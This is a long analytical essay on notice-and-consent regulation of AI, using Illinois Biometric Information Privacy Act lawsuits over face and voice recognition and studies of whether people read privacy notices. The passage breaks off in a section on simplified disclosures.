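# Notice and consent as a way to govern AI: the evidence from biometric privacy lawsuits

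## What notice and consent means, and what the Illinois law requires

Notice and consent is a way of regulating what organisations do with information about people. An organisation may do something with the information if it tells people about it and they agree, or at least do not object. Website privacy policies and cookie banners work this way. So do many of the rules legislators have written for AI, which require a company to tell people what a system does and either get their consent or let them opt out.

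The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA) has the longest record of any such rule that private people can enforce in court. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand and face, so it applies to face and voice recognition. *Identifiable to Whom?* (Ferrero, 2025) reports several thousand lawsuits under the Act since 2018.

### Where the idea comes from

In the early 1970s an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), studied what computers were doing to record keeping. After hearing more than 100 witnesses it proposed a Code of Fair Information Practice built on five principles:

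- No organisation may keep a record system whose very existence is secret.
- People can find out what a record about them contains and how the organisation uses it.
- People can stop an organisation from using information for a new purpose without their consent.
- People can correct their records.
- The organisation must make sure that the data are reliable and take precautions against misuse.

Only one of the five involves consent. The committee saw nothing unfair in trading some privacy for a benefit, but thought that "both parties to the exchange should participate in setting the terms".

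By the late 1990s the emphasis had moved to notice and choice. In *Fair Information Practice Principles*, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1998), the federal consumer protection agency, called notice "the most fundamental principle", reasoning that people cannot make an informed decision about a practice they do not know about. It put choice second and described two forms of it. Under opt-in, nothing happens until a person agrees, while under opt-out, the practice goes ahead unless the person objects. The two differ only in how they treat people who do nothing, which is what most people do most of the time. Solove (2024) explains in *Murky Consent* that American privacy law leans towards opt-out, while the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation uses opt-in. BIPA also uses opt-in.

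Lawmakers have several reasons to like notice and consent, including its respect for individual choice. Solove quotes the philosopher Heidi Hurd, who called consent "moral magic" because it "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". A face scan can likewise be an intrusion or a convenience, and the person scanned seems the right one to decide which. Some people gladly trade their data for a discount. The approach also spares the state a great deal of work, because officials don't have to decide in advance which uses of which data to allow. It also suits new technology. The FTC (1999) told Congress that self-regulation, which then meant mostly posted privacy notices, was the "least intrusive and most efficient" course while the technology was changing so fast.

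Solove thinks most privacy consent is a fiction, but he does not want to abolish it. *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013) had already explained why. Consent is often not meaningful, but rules that override it deny people the choice even more directly.

### How a machine recognises a face or a voice

A face recognition system compares faces by turning each one into a list of numbers, called a faceprint or face template. The software first finds a face in the image, then measures it. The plaintiffs in the Seventh Circuit's *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America* (2026), a case about a photo gallery app, described an algorithm that measures the size, spacing and position of the eyes, nose, mouth, chin and other landmarks. Newer systems use a neural network that learns what to measure. Engineers train it on many photographs until it gives nearly the same list for two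 pictures of one person and very different lists for pictures of different people.

Voice recognition works the same way. The software cuts a recording into very short slices, measures how much sound energy each slice has at each frequency, and condenses the pattern into a list of numbers called a voiceprint.

The software compares two prints by calculating the distance between their lists, and it reports a match if that distance is below a threshold. Loosening the threshold makes the system confuse more strangers with one another, while tightening it makes it fail to recognise more of the right people.

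Companies use matching in two ways. In verification, the system checks a person against one stored print. The Illinois Supreme Court's *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entertainment Corp* (2019) concerned an amusement park that, according to the complaint, scanned season-pass holders' thumbs when they signed up and again at the gate on later visits. In identification, the system checks an unknown person against everybody in a database. Clearview AI, the company in the Seventh Circuit's *Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021), copied photographs from social media sites, computed a face scan from each, and built a database with billions of entries. When a client, often a police force, uploads a picture of a stranger, Clearview's software computes a new scan, searches the database for a match, and returns the matching photograph and the site it came from.

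Consent is much easier to get from the pass holder, who can be handed a form at the gate, than from the people in Clearview's database, who may never have heard of the company.

### Why Illinois acted in 2008

Pay By Touch let shoppers pay by pressing a finger to a scanner. On 30 May 2008, Representative Kathy Ryg, the bill's sponsor in the House, said that the company ran the largest fingerprint scan system in Illinois, had filed for bankruptcy, and stopped its service in March. A bankruptcy court in California had just approved the sale of its database. Thousands of customers of Jewel-Osco, Shell and other chains were "wondering what will become of their biometric and financial data", according to the Illinois House of Representatives' *Transcription Debate* (2008).

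Senator Terry Link filed the bill on 14 February, shortly before the shutdown. The findings in the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* as introduced named Pay By Touch, but only as an example of a new technology being tested in the state. A House *Amendment to Senate Bill 2400* replaced the name with "finger-scan technologies". A House amendment also made a much larger change by removing public agencies from the bill, which had originally covered both them and private companies.

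According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of SB 2400* (2008), the Senate passed the bill 58 to 0, the House passed an amended version 113 to 0, the Senate accepted the amendments 42 to 0, and the governor signed it on 3 October 2008. The unanimous votes have limited significance. Ryg said she knew of no opposition and offered to take questions, but no member asked one. Minutes earlier, the House had passed a bill on the filing date of state property reports by the same 113 to 0.

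The legislators gave their reasons in the findings of the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008). A person can change a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint, and nobody yet knew the full effects of the technology. Many people were also avoiding biometric transactions out of distrust, so the legislators presented regulation partly as a way to make the public comfortable with biometrics, not to end their use.

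### What section 15 demands

The Act protects a "biometric identifier", meaning a retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry. It also protects "biometric information", meaning any information based on an identifier and used to identify someone, so the Act still applies if a company discards the scan and keeps only the data derived from it. The definition of an identifier excludes photographs themselves, and courts have argued at length over its limits. Section 15 places five duties on private entities.

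| Subsection | Duty | Does the person's agreement matter? |
|---|---|---|
| 15(a) | Publish a schedule for keeping and destroying the data, and follow it | No |
| 15(b) | Give written notice and obtain a written release before collecting | Yes |
| 15(c) | Do not sell or otherwise profit from the data | No |
| 15(d) | Do not disclose the data, with four exceptions | Yes, as one of the four |
| 15(e) | Keep the data secure | No |

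Section 15(b) requires notice and consent in the full sense. Before a company collects biometric data, it must tell the person in writing that it is collecting or storing the data, for what specific purpose, and for how long. It must then receive a "written release", which since August 2024 may be an electronic signature. For a child, a parent can receive the notice and sign. According to the complaint in *Rosenbach*, a park scanned a 14-year-old's thumb without written notice or a release when he collected a season pass on a school trip. His mother learned of it only when she asked for the paperwork and he told her that the park now did it all by fingerprint.

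In employment, the definition of a written release also includes one that the worker signs "as a condition of employment". An employer can therefore comply in full by requiring staff to sign to keep their jobs.

Under Section 15(d), a company may disclose biometric data if the person consents, and the consent need not be a written release. The company may also disclose the data without consent to complete a financial transaction that the person requested, to comply with a law, or to answer a warrant or subpoena.

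Section 15(c) has no consent exception. A company in possession of biometric data may not "sell, lease, trade, or otherwise profit from" it, whatever the person has signed. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, said the provision "flatly prohibits for-profit transactions". The judges compared it with federal rules that let people possess parts of certain protected birds but not sell them. The rationale is that companies have less reason to gather or keep the data if nobody can make money from it. Here the state decides which use to allow, a kind of decision that notice and consent is supposed to make unnecessary.

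Section 15(a) mainly requires companies to delete biometric data. A company must destroy the data once the original purpose is satisfied or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. This deadline applies even if the person has signed a release. The company must also publish its deletion schedule, which gives a kind of notice but doesn't require anyone's agreement. The Seventh Circuit has treated the duty to publish as one owed to the public generally.

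Section 15(e) requires a company to protect biometric data with the care that is reasonable in its industry, and at least as well as it protects other sensitive information, such as account numbers and PINs.

Ferrero sums up the Act as "an informed consent regime". That describes 15(b) and part of 15(d), but the other duties would be much the same in a law that never mentioned consent. In the Pay By Touch affair, shoppers who paid with a finger knew that some company had their fingerprint, but they could not control where it went when the company failed. The rules on deletion, sale and disclosure address that problem far more directly than a consent form at sign-up would.

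### The right to sue

The Act names no agency to enforce it. Section 20 instead creates a private right of action, which lets the affected person sue the violator. The 1973 committee had recommended the same approach, including fixed damages and lawyers' fees.

"Any person aggrieved" by a violation can recover $1,000 if the company was negligent and $5,000 if it acted intentionally or recklessly, or the actual loss if that is larger. The amounts fixed by the law are called statutory damages, and a plaintiff can claim them without proving any loss. The winner can also recover lawyers' fees and costs, and the court can order the company to change its conduct.

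A $1,000 claim is hardly worth a lawyer's time, but in a class action, a few people can sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim. A company that scans 10,000 customers without a release faces $10 million in damages if it was negligent and $50 million if it was reckless, counting one violation per customer. The original law allowed recovery "for each violation" but didn't explain whether every new scan of the same finger counted again. Billions of dollars came to depend on the answer before the legislature limited the count in 2024.

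Section 20 applies to a violation of any part of the Act. A plaintiff can recover the same $1,000 for a missing consent form as for a sale of biometric data that the Act prohibits even with consent, so a large settlement is not in itself evidence about consent.

### Four tests for a notice-and-consent rule

Reidenberg (2015) separates wrongs that a better notice could prevent from wrongs that no notice can cure, which lie outside the "zone of effectiveness" of regulation by notice. Finding where that zone ends requires following a rule from its text to its effects, and the rule can fail at four points along the way.

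1. Does the rule reach the AI use? BIPA does not apply to state and local government, to contractors while they work for it, or to financial institutions under the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. A system outside the definitions owes nobody a notice, however intrusive it is.

2. Does the rule inform people? Delivering a document is not enough. People have to come away with some idea of what the system does with their data and what could go wrong.

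3. Does the rule give people a real choice? Solove counts consent as meaningful only if it is informed, free of coercion and undue manipulation, and given by someone able to weigh the risks. Sometimes nobody can even put the question. A post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, *Illinois Supreme Court Authorizes Biometric Lawsuits Without Any Allegation of Harm* (2019), pointed out that an online photo service has effectively no way to get consent from strangers who appear in its users' pictures.

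4. Does the rule change what firms do? A company might delete its faceprints, drop a feature, keep the data on the customer's own phone, or just add a form and carry on as before. The form satisfies 15(b) completely. Where a company does more than that, the cause still needs checking: if it stopped selling faceprints it may have been obeying 15(c), and if it purged old ones, 15(a), and neither change would be evidence that asking people for permission works.

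## Which AI systems the law reaches

Someone who sues over a missing notice has to show that the data is a biometric identifier or information based on one, and that the company has the data. A park that scans visitors' thumbs at the gate clearly reads their fingerprints and has them afterwards, but a company can dispute both points if its software works on photographs or runs on a phone the customer owns. Section 15(a), on retention schedules, applies to a company in possession of the data, while section 15(b), on notice and written releases, applies to one that collects or otherwise obtains it.

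### Faceprints made from photographs

BIPA's definition of a biometric identifier excludes photographs, and its definition of biometric information excludes anything derived from an excluded item. In their defence, photo companies argued that the Act therefore doesn't cover a faceprint computed from a photograph, and that a "scan of face geometry" must mean a scan of someone standing in front of a sensor.

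In Rivera v. Google (2017), a case about face templates that Google made from pictures taken on Android phones, a federal judge in Chicago rejected the argument that a template is only information derived from a photograph. He reasoned that a template is itself a scan of face geometry, which the law's definition lists without specifying how a company must take the scan. Fortune (2017) reported that the same defence failed that year for Shutterfly, which had compiled a large database of faces to help customers tag their albums. It also failed for Facebook in the case over its photo-tagging feature.

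These rulings brought most face recognition on ordinary pictures under the Act. They also left companies to work out how to deal with strangers who appear in their users' pictures.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, faced that problem in Zellmer v. Meta (2024). Clayton Zellmer didn't use Facebook, but his friends uploaded pictures of him. Mintz's *String Of Numbers Or Identifier* (2024) describes how Facebook's tagging feature compared the faces in each new photo with known photos of its users. For every face it found, the software computed a string of numbers called a face signature and looked for a user whose stored template was close to it. Facebook had no template for Zellmer, so it found no match.

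The trial judge had thought it unreasonable to make a company get consent from strangers. The appeals judges disagreed, ruling that the Act protects anyone whose identifiers a company holds, customer or not. Meta still won because its evidence showed that a face signature cannot identify anyone. Zellmer argued that the signatures could at least be used to predict age and gender, but the judges found this insufficient because many people share the same age and gender. The law firm Mintz saw the decision as "a plausible path forward" for companies that offer face matching.

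After Zellmer, an identifier has to be able to identify someone. This test is hard to apply because a string of numbers can't be linked to a person by itself, and what a company can learn from it depends on what other data the company holds. When a new photo showed a Facebook user who had a template, the same kind of signature did lead to a name, which was the purpose of the feature. A judge who looks only at the numbers will exclude more AI systems from the law than a judge who also looks at the company's customer list.

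### Control of the software and control of the data

The question of who has the data produced the most important ruling for consumer AI so far, *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*, which the Seventh Circuit decided on 7 August 2026. The plaintiffs owned Samsung phones and tablets. The preinstalled gallery app scanned each picture they saved, made a template of every face, and stacked pictures of the same person together. According to the plaintiffs, nobody could switch this off, and Samsung neither told them about it nor asked for a release. A district judge dismissed the case, and the appeals judges agreed with him. They assumed for the sake of argument that the templates were biometric data, and reasoned as follows:

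1. The Act doesn't define "possession", "collect", "capture" or "obtain", so the words have their ordinary meanings.
2. The Illinois Supreme Court, interpreting a different statute in 2005, had said that people possess a thing when they take control of it or hold it at their disposal. A state appellate court had since used that definition for section 15(a).
3. In Cothron v. White Castle (2023), a case about fingerprint scans at a fast-food chain, the Illinois Supreme Court had said that the verbs in section 15(b) "all mean to gain control".
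4. Both duties therefore require control, and it must be control of the data.
5. The plaintiffs described how Samsung supplied the phone and the app, but alleged nothing from which a judge could infer that Samsung controlled the templates.

Whether the law reaches an AI system depends almost entirely on the fourth step, and judges had split over it. In Hazlitt v. Apple (2021), a judge in southern Illinois let a similar case go ahead because the plaintiffs alleged that only Apple, and not users, could access or delete the faceprints on users' devices. In Bhavilai v. Microsoft (2024), a judge in Chicago dismissed a suit over face-scanning software in Windows. He wrote that Microsoft controlled the software, but that the plaintiff had confused "providing the tool" with "using the tool".

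In Barnett v. Apple (2022), a case about unlocking an iPhone with a finger or a face, the Illinois Appellate Court had reasoned in much the same way as the Chicago judge. The state judges wrote that saying Apple collects the data because its software does "equates the product with the company". In their view, the user captures her own biometric data, using the phone as a tool.

The Seventh Circuit sided with Bhavilai and Barnett, and explained why by comparison with a camera lucida, an old drawing aid that uses a prism to project an image of the sitter onto paper for an artist to trace. If a buyer sketches realistic portraits with one and keeps them in a portfolio, the device has in a sense captured the sitters' faces, but the company that sold it has no control over the portfolio. The buyer might also use the device only to draw fruit.

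The plaintiffs also argued that the templates might have gone to Samsung's cloud, because the app let users back up photographs there. They cited Samsung's privacy policy, in which the company said it "may collect" biometrics. The judges found the cloud argument a guess and the policy too general to show that Samsung had gathered these particular data.

The camera lucida analogy is imperfect because the owner of a camera lucida decides which faces to draw, while the owner of a Samsung phone decides only to take a picture, and the app then makes the template without asking. The Barnett judges had noted that Apple's customers could turn off the feature and delete the data, but the Seventh Circuit relied on Barnett in a case where, according to the plaintiffs, customers could do neither. Treating the user as the one who captures the data also leads to an odd result, because BIPA's definition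 of a private entity includes individuals. Read literally, the Act would require the phone's owner to give notice to everyone whose face the app scans.

Still, there are good reasons for the result. Samsung can't sell a template that never leaves the customer's phone, lose it in a data breach, or have it auctioned off in a bankruptcy, as Pay By Touch's database was. Legislators wrote the Act with such risks in mind, and the Seventh Circuit thought templates "parked" on a user's own device were too far from what the legislators were trying to regulate.

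More troubling, the judges required plaintiffs to give specific facts about where the data go before demanding the company's internal documents, even though they accepted that technology companies know far more about their own systems than customers do. This means people who complain that nobody told them how a system works must first find out for themselves, and the judges suggested they look in patents and other public disclosures.

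Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data That Remains* (2026), written for companies that face such suits, advises them to consider designs that keep biometric data on the device and give the company no access to it. According to Mayer Brown, most BIPA cases end up in the federal courts that must follow the ruling. State courts don't have to follow it, and the Illinois Supreme Court could still read the Act differently from how the Seventh Circuit predicted it would.

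### A camera in the dashboard

A year earlier, a car buyer had lost on the same ground. Kathleen deGrasse bought a Hyundai Santa Fe in July 2024. She discovered that it had an infrared camera pointed at the driver only when her arm blocked the lens and the car displayed a warning. The camera is part of a system that tracks the driver's eyes. For example, it warns a driver who looks away from the road for more than three seconds at over 20 kilometres an hour, or whose eyes stay closed for more than two seconds at over 10. When she tried to switch the system off, the car also disabled cruise control. She went back to the dealership, where the salesperson said he hadn't known about the camera either.

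If the aim is to tell people what an AI system does, notice failed completely in *DeGrasse v. Hyundai Motor America* (2025), a suit over eye-tracking data held in a car's computer. Judge Matthew Kennelly nevertheless dismissed the suit. DeGrasse alleged that a dealer could retrieve the data by plugging a cable into the computer, but not that Hyundai had ever done so or had received the data in any other way. Kennelly wrote that a customer's ignorance of what happens to the data does not come close to showing that the company collected them. He did not need to decide whether eye-tracking data count as an identifier.

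DeGrasse appealed. *7th Circ. May Seek Ill. Justices' Input In Hyundai BIPA Row* (Bott, 2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit's judges seemed to doubt that Hyundai had any control over the data at the hearing on 11 February 2026, though one of them suggested that the Illinois Supreme Court might have to answer the question. Kennelly's dismissal is the last known ruling in the case, and the Samsung decision six months after the hearing probably hurt DeGrasse's chances.

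### Encrypted faceprints on Apple's servers

On 30 September 2026, eight weeks after the Samsung decision, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel refused to end Doe v. Apple, formerly Hazlitt v. Apple. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) reports her description of the technology. Apple installs the Photos app on its devices, and users cannot remove it. A neural network examines every photo for faces, facial landmarks and upper bodies, and draws a box around each. The software cuts out a "face crop" and a "torso crop", turns the face into a faceprint of 128 numbers, and groups pictures of the same person in an album called People.

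Apple admits that it published no retention policy for the People album, gave no notice and obtained no written consent from any user in Illinois, but it argues that the Act doesn't apply. *Apple says BIPA does not apply to People album feature* (MLex, 2025) summarises the company's court filing, which maintains that the album does not establish anyone's actual identity and that Apple neither sees nor controls its contents. Faceprints can travel from the device to Apple's servers through iCloud, its storage service, which complicates this defence. *Apple battles over encryption protections for biometrics in US Photos app case* (Swift, 2026) reports that Apple replied at a hearing in August that the data are fully encrypted once they leave the device.

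Rosenstengel held that encryption does not prevent control, because Apple can still lock, move or delete the synced data. Her reasoning fits the Illinois Supreme Court's definition, under which people possess whatever they hold at their disposal. It fits the Samsung opinion less well, because the judges there asked whether the company could "access, modify, or use" the data, and a company without the key can do little of that beyond deleting them.

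Rosenstengel left the rest for trial as questions of fact: whether the 128 numbers amount to a scan of face geometry, whether they are enough to identify someone, and who controls the faceprints that never leave a user's device. So neither side won on liability. Apple did win on the face crops. Rosenstengel decertified the class that had based its claim on them alone, which is consistent with the exclusion for photographs.

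Rosenstengel certified the case as a class action on 5 June. The plaintiffs estimate that the classes could include as many as 6.5 million people, according to Beecher Local's *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans* (2026). Rosenstengel reasoned that the main questions have the same answer for everyone. For example, Apple knows its customers' names and email addresses, so a jury can decide once for the whole class whether Apple could identify them from a faceprint, alone or combined with those records. She also saw no need to ask what each user knew about the feature, according to MLex's summary of the order, *In US privacy case over Apple Photo app, plaintiffs win class certification* (2026). A user who understood and liked the People album therefore has the same claim as one who had never heard of it. Young's *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*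 (2026) reports that the Seventh Circuit later refused to hear Apple's appeal against certification.

Lovejoy (2026), in *No, Apple Photos face recognition is not a privacy threat*, sides with Apple because the recognition runs on the user's device, unlike Facebook's tagging. Lovejoy seems right that Apple's system is less risky, since Apple's servers receive numbers that Apple says it can't read, while Facebook matched faces itself. But Apple could also have shown people a notice and a consent button before the first scan, and encryption is no reason to omit them.

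Taken together, the cases turn mostly on where the data are.

| Case | Where the biometric data were, according to the plaintiffs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Heard v. Becton, Dickinson (2021) | On the company's fingerprint devices and its servers | Went ahead |
| Barnett v. Apple (2022) | On the phone; users could turn the feature off | Dismissed |
| Bhavilai v. Microsoft (2024) | On the user's computer | Dismissed |
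| DeGrasse v. Hyundai (2025) | In the car's computer | Dismissed |
| G.T. v. Samsung (2026) | On the phone; users could not turn the feature off | Dismissed |
| Doe v. Apple (2026) | On the device and, through iCloud, on Apple's servers | Going towards trial |

It made no visible difference to any of these results whether the customer knew about the system or could refuse it. This is odd for a consent law, but it follows from the Act's wording. The Act regulates companies that take biometric data, so a company has to ask for a person's consent only if it takes that person's data.

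### Exempt organisations

Even a company that clearly collects faceprints may be exempt from the Act because of the kind of company it is or what it is doing.

The Act excludes information captured from a patient in a health care setting, and information collected, used or stored for treatment, payment or operations under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Sellers of glasses have tried to use both exclusions. Gunnar Optiks offers an online tool that maps a shopper's face to show how a pair of glasses would look. According to Quarles' *Seventh Circuit Narrows BIPA Healthcare Exemption*, an Illinois appellate court decided in September 2024 that an online shop is not a health care setting, so in federal court the company argued instead that it collected the data for treatment.

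A district judge accepted that, but on 10 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit revived the case. Its judges asked whether the data served health care, and the fact that glasses relate to eyes isn't enough to show that. The case went back for more evidence, so Gunnar may still win. In March the same court upheld a class of Illinois users of Amazon's virtual try-on feature, according to *Svoboda v. Amazon.com Inc* (2026), a case summary by the Illinois State Bar Association.

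The exemption for financial institutions is cruder, covering any institution subject to the privacy title of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, and its affiliates, whatever they do with the data. Several federal judges have applied it to universities because universities handle student loans.

On 28 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that Nuance Communications, which supplied voice identification to a customer's financial planning firm, was itself exempt, according to ISBA's *Cisneros v. Nuance Communications, Inc* (2026). Meta is accused of using Facebook and Instagram users' facial data to train AI models. It has told a judge that it is also exempt because it has a financial services subsidiary, according to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*. If that argument succeeds, any large technology company with a payments business could try it.

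The exemption rests on the theory that federal law already protects bank customers' privacy. The federal rules generally let customers opt out of some kinds of data sharing, but they don't require a bank to get a written release before taking a voiceprint.

State and local government agencies are exempt, so the law does not cover police face recognition, probably the use that worries people most. Their contractors are exempt "when working for" the agency. In *Ernest Payton et al. v. Union Pacific*, truck drivers sued the railway company over fingerprint scans at its freight yards. Union Pacific tried to extend this exemption to the whole company, arguing that it qualified because it held government contracts from 2013 to 2021.

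An Illinois appellate panel decided in April 2026 that the exemption for government contractors in the state's biometric privacy law (BIPA) covers only what a contractor does within its government work (Wood, 2026, *Illinois Panel Limits BIPA Exemption For Gov't Contractors*). Truckers suing Union Pacific over fingerprint scans can go ahead with their suit (Bilyk, 2026, *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit*). A company that sells face recognition to both the police and shops would therefore still have to give notice for its work with the shops.

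### Training data collected in another state

Illinois law generally applies only to conduct that takes place primarily and substantially in Illinois. For AI training, that limit may matter more than any of the exemptions. In Vance v. Microsoft and Vance v. Amazon, two Illinois residents sued the companies for downloading Diversity in Faces, a collection of about a million face images that IBM put together for research on fairer face recognition. The collection included pictures the plaintiffs had posted on the photo site Flickr. Although the plaintiffs lived in Illinois and had uploaded their pictures there, a federal judge in Seattle ruled for both companies in 2022 because they had downloaded and worked with the images outside the state.

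In the Facebook tagging case in 2019, the Ninth Circuit was more favorable to the plaintiffs. It thought the legislators had probably meant to protect people in Illinois even if some of the activity, such as processing on a server, took place elsewhere. The cases differ because Facebook dealt with people who used its service in Illinois, while Microsoft and Amazon had no dealings with the people in the IBM collection. A developer that gathers faces from the web can therefore stay beyond the Act by doing the work in Washington or California, although the people in its dataset are the least likely to know they are in it.

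### Suits against current AI products

Lawyers are now bringing BIPA cases over generative AI and AI assistants. *Map of BIPA Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2026), from the AI litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, shows twelve cases as of 28 May 2026, ten of them in federal court in Chicago. The defendants include Google, Meta, Microsoft, the voice generator ElevenLabs and the music generator Suno. Three of the twelve cases concern Fireflies.AI, which sells an assistant that records and transcribes online meetings.

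In October, Cesar Padilla sued over Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot. He had uploaded selfies and asked for new images of himself, including a professional headshot. He alleges that Grok captured biometrics from the selfies and kept them without his written consent, according to MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026). Cities 92.9 reported that Google faces a similar suit over photos that people edited with its Gemini model.

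Control should be easier to prove here than in the Samsung case, because the user sends the picture to the company. It is much less clear whether the company collects an identifier. An image model has to represent a face in numbers to redraw it in a suit and tie, and those numbers must capture the likeness or the headshot would look like someone else. But the model does not need to measure the distance between the eyes or compare the face with anyone else's. Under the reasoning in Zellmer, the plaintiffs would have to show that the numbers could identify Padilla. Requiring a written release also seems odd here, because Padilla chose to upload his face and so knew that Grok would process it. But he may not have known whether the company would keep anything afterwards, which is one of the things a BIPA notice has to cover.

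The voice cases depend on a similar distinction, because BIPA covers voiceprints but doesn't mention ordinary recordings. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) alleges that a voiceprint reflects habits of speech such as accent and cadence, as well as the pitch and timbre of the voice. A program that only turns speech into text doesn't obviously need a voiceprint. A meeting assistant that labels who said what has to tell the voices apart, usually by computing something like a voiceprint for each speaker.

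Meeting assistants also raise Zellmer's problem of the stranger. The customer who invites the assistant has an account and has accepted its terms, but the other people on the call may have done neither. Katelin Cruz, the plaintiff in *Cruz v. Fireflies.AI Corp* (2026), says she had done neither. Asking the other people for consent would be easy, unlike with photographs from the web, because everybody is present and the software could show them the request on screen before it starts to analyse their voices.

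Meta faces the broadest claims. Plaintiffs' lawyers, in a press release carried by Orange Leader, allege that it used pictures from its platforms to train image generators and to develop "NameTag", face recognition for its smart glasses. They say NameTag could turn a face seen through the glasses into a faceprint and compare it with data from images people had uploaded. Such a system would clearly identify people, including strangers on the street.

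The law is harder to apply to training an image generator, because a model can learn what faces look like in general without keeping a faceprint of any particular person. In the training case where Meta claims the financial exemption, it also argues that the plaintiffs can't show it used their photos. They probably can't without Meta's records. These are all still accusations, and a judge may not decide for years whether a generative model takes biometric identifiers at all.

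### Uses that take no identifier

Much of what people fear from AI involves no faceprint or voiceprint. A lender can score applicants from their payment records. A chatbot company could infer a user's politics or health from what they type. BIPA covers neither practice, however much the inference reveals.

Emotion recognition is a closer case. Suppose a shop's camera estimates whether customers look annoyed. The software may well locate and measure their eyes and mouths, which sounds like a scan of face geometry. But if it reports "annoyed" and discards the measurements, the shop has a good argument from Zellmer that it never held anything that could identify a customer. Hyundai made a similar argument about its eye tracking, and Kennelly left the question open.

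Most of these gaps exist because legislators wrote BIPA with stolen fingerprints in mind, not because the law relies on consent. The 1973 committee's principles applied to records about people in general, so they would have covered the lender's file. A separate Illinois statute, in force since 2020, requires employers to explain the AI they use to assess video interviews and get the applicant's consent first, whether or not the software identifies anyone. Legislators could write the same rule for loans or chatbots.

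Consent would be hard to obtain for the shop camera even if a wider definition covered it. A lender or an employer knows who the applicant is and can ask. A shop whose software recognises nobody could put up a sign, but it couldn't collect a written release from everyone who walks in. Respecting a refusal would also be hard, because the camera would have to recognise the customers who said no on their next visit in order to leave them out, which would require their faceprints.

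## Whether people read and understand privacy notices

Under BIPA, a company has legally informed people once it gives them a document with the required contents, even if they don't read it. For more than twenty years, researchers have studied what people do with such documents, but mostly the long privacy policies and licence agreements of websites and software. Their results therefore apply only partly to the page that an employer hands a new worker before the first fingerprint scan.

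### The time it would take

In 2008, McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how long Americans would need to read the policy of every website they visited, once a year. They worked it out as follows:

1. They counted the words in the policies of 75 popular websites. The shortest had 144 words, the longest 7,669 and the typical one 2,514.
2. At 250 words a minute, a normal speed for someone with a high school education, the typical policy takes about 10 minutes.
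3. According to the ratings company Nielsen, the average user visited dozens of different sites a month. After allowing for sites that people visited both at work and at home, the researchers settled on 59 at work and 112 at home.
4. Multiplying by twelve would count the same favourite sites again every month, so they scaled the yearly totals down to 66% for work and 74% for home. That left 467 + 995 = 1,462 sites a year.
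5. Reading 1,462 policies at 10 minutes each takes about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day.

Americans then spent an estimated 72 minutes a day online. With shorter or longer policies the total ranged from 181 to 304 hours. (The paper's conclusion gives 201 hours, which doesn't match its own table.)

Step 4 is the weakest, because McDonald and Cranor knew of no study that measured how many sites people visit in a year. Their best-known figure, a national cost of $781 billion a year, is weaker still, because about $617 billion of it comes from reading at work, where they valued an hour at twice the average wage. But the conclusion doesn't depend on a precise estimate. If the true reading time were a quarter of what they estimated, reading every policy would still take a week and a half of full-time work each year.

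### How many people open the documents

Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of them read only a small part of it. The study observed real shoppers rather than laboratory participants.

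Opening a licence is easy, so Bakos and colleagues concluded that the obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding it. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* supports this conclusion. It found that displaying a licence more prominently hardly increased the number of readers, and that those who did read it were just as likely to buy the software when the terms were one-sided.

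Reading rates appear much higher in surveys. In one by the Pew Research Center, 65% of Americans over 50 said they read privacy policies. People may be embarrassed to admit that they don't, or may count a glance as reading.

People who don't look at privacy information may still care about their privacy. Svirsky (2025) offered people a choice between keeping their Facebook profile private and taking a 50-cent bonus. When they could see the trade-off, 67% kept the profile private. When they had to click to see it, 56% didn't click, and only 40% ended up with a private profile. So some people gave up privacy that they would have kept if they could have seen the trade-off without clicking.

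### The first-born child clause

In the best-known experiment on the subject, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (*The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, 2016) invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network called "NameDrop". Its terms of service required users to "immediately assign their first-born child" to the network (quoted in Sovern, *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*) and allowed it to share data with employers and the National Security Agency.

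Seventy-four percent of the students joined without opening the privacy policy. Nobody could skip the terms of service, which should have taken at least 15 minutes to read, but the average student spent 51 seconds on them and half spent 14 seconds or less. Although 93% accepted the terms, 98% missed the two clauses, so most of the few who refused must have done so for a reason other than those clauses.

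In *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated their experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over. This time 77.6% skipped the privacy policy. The policy now let the company turn on a user's camera or microphone at any time, and 91.4% agreed to it. The terms of service required users to give up a kidney or other "redundant organ", and 83.4% accepted.

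These numbers are easy to overinterpret. The older participants thought they were reviewing a site before its launch, and the researchers had told them that their accounts could be deleted afterwards. No court would enforce the kidney clause, and someone who assumes that the law forbids outrageous terms can sensibly skip reading them. That assumption is less safe for data, because a customer's agreement is often what makes a use of data legal.

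### Shorter and clearer notices

Reformers usually respond to such findings by asking for better notices. *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) tested whether better notices help. Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book on the failure of mandatory disclosure, so he and Chilton circulated their paper before collecting the data, to show that they hadn't adjusted the analysis to fit his views.

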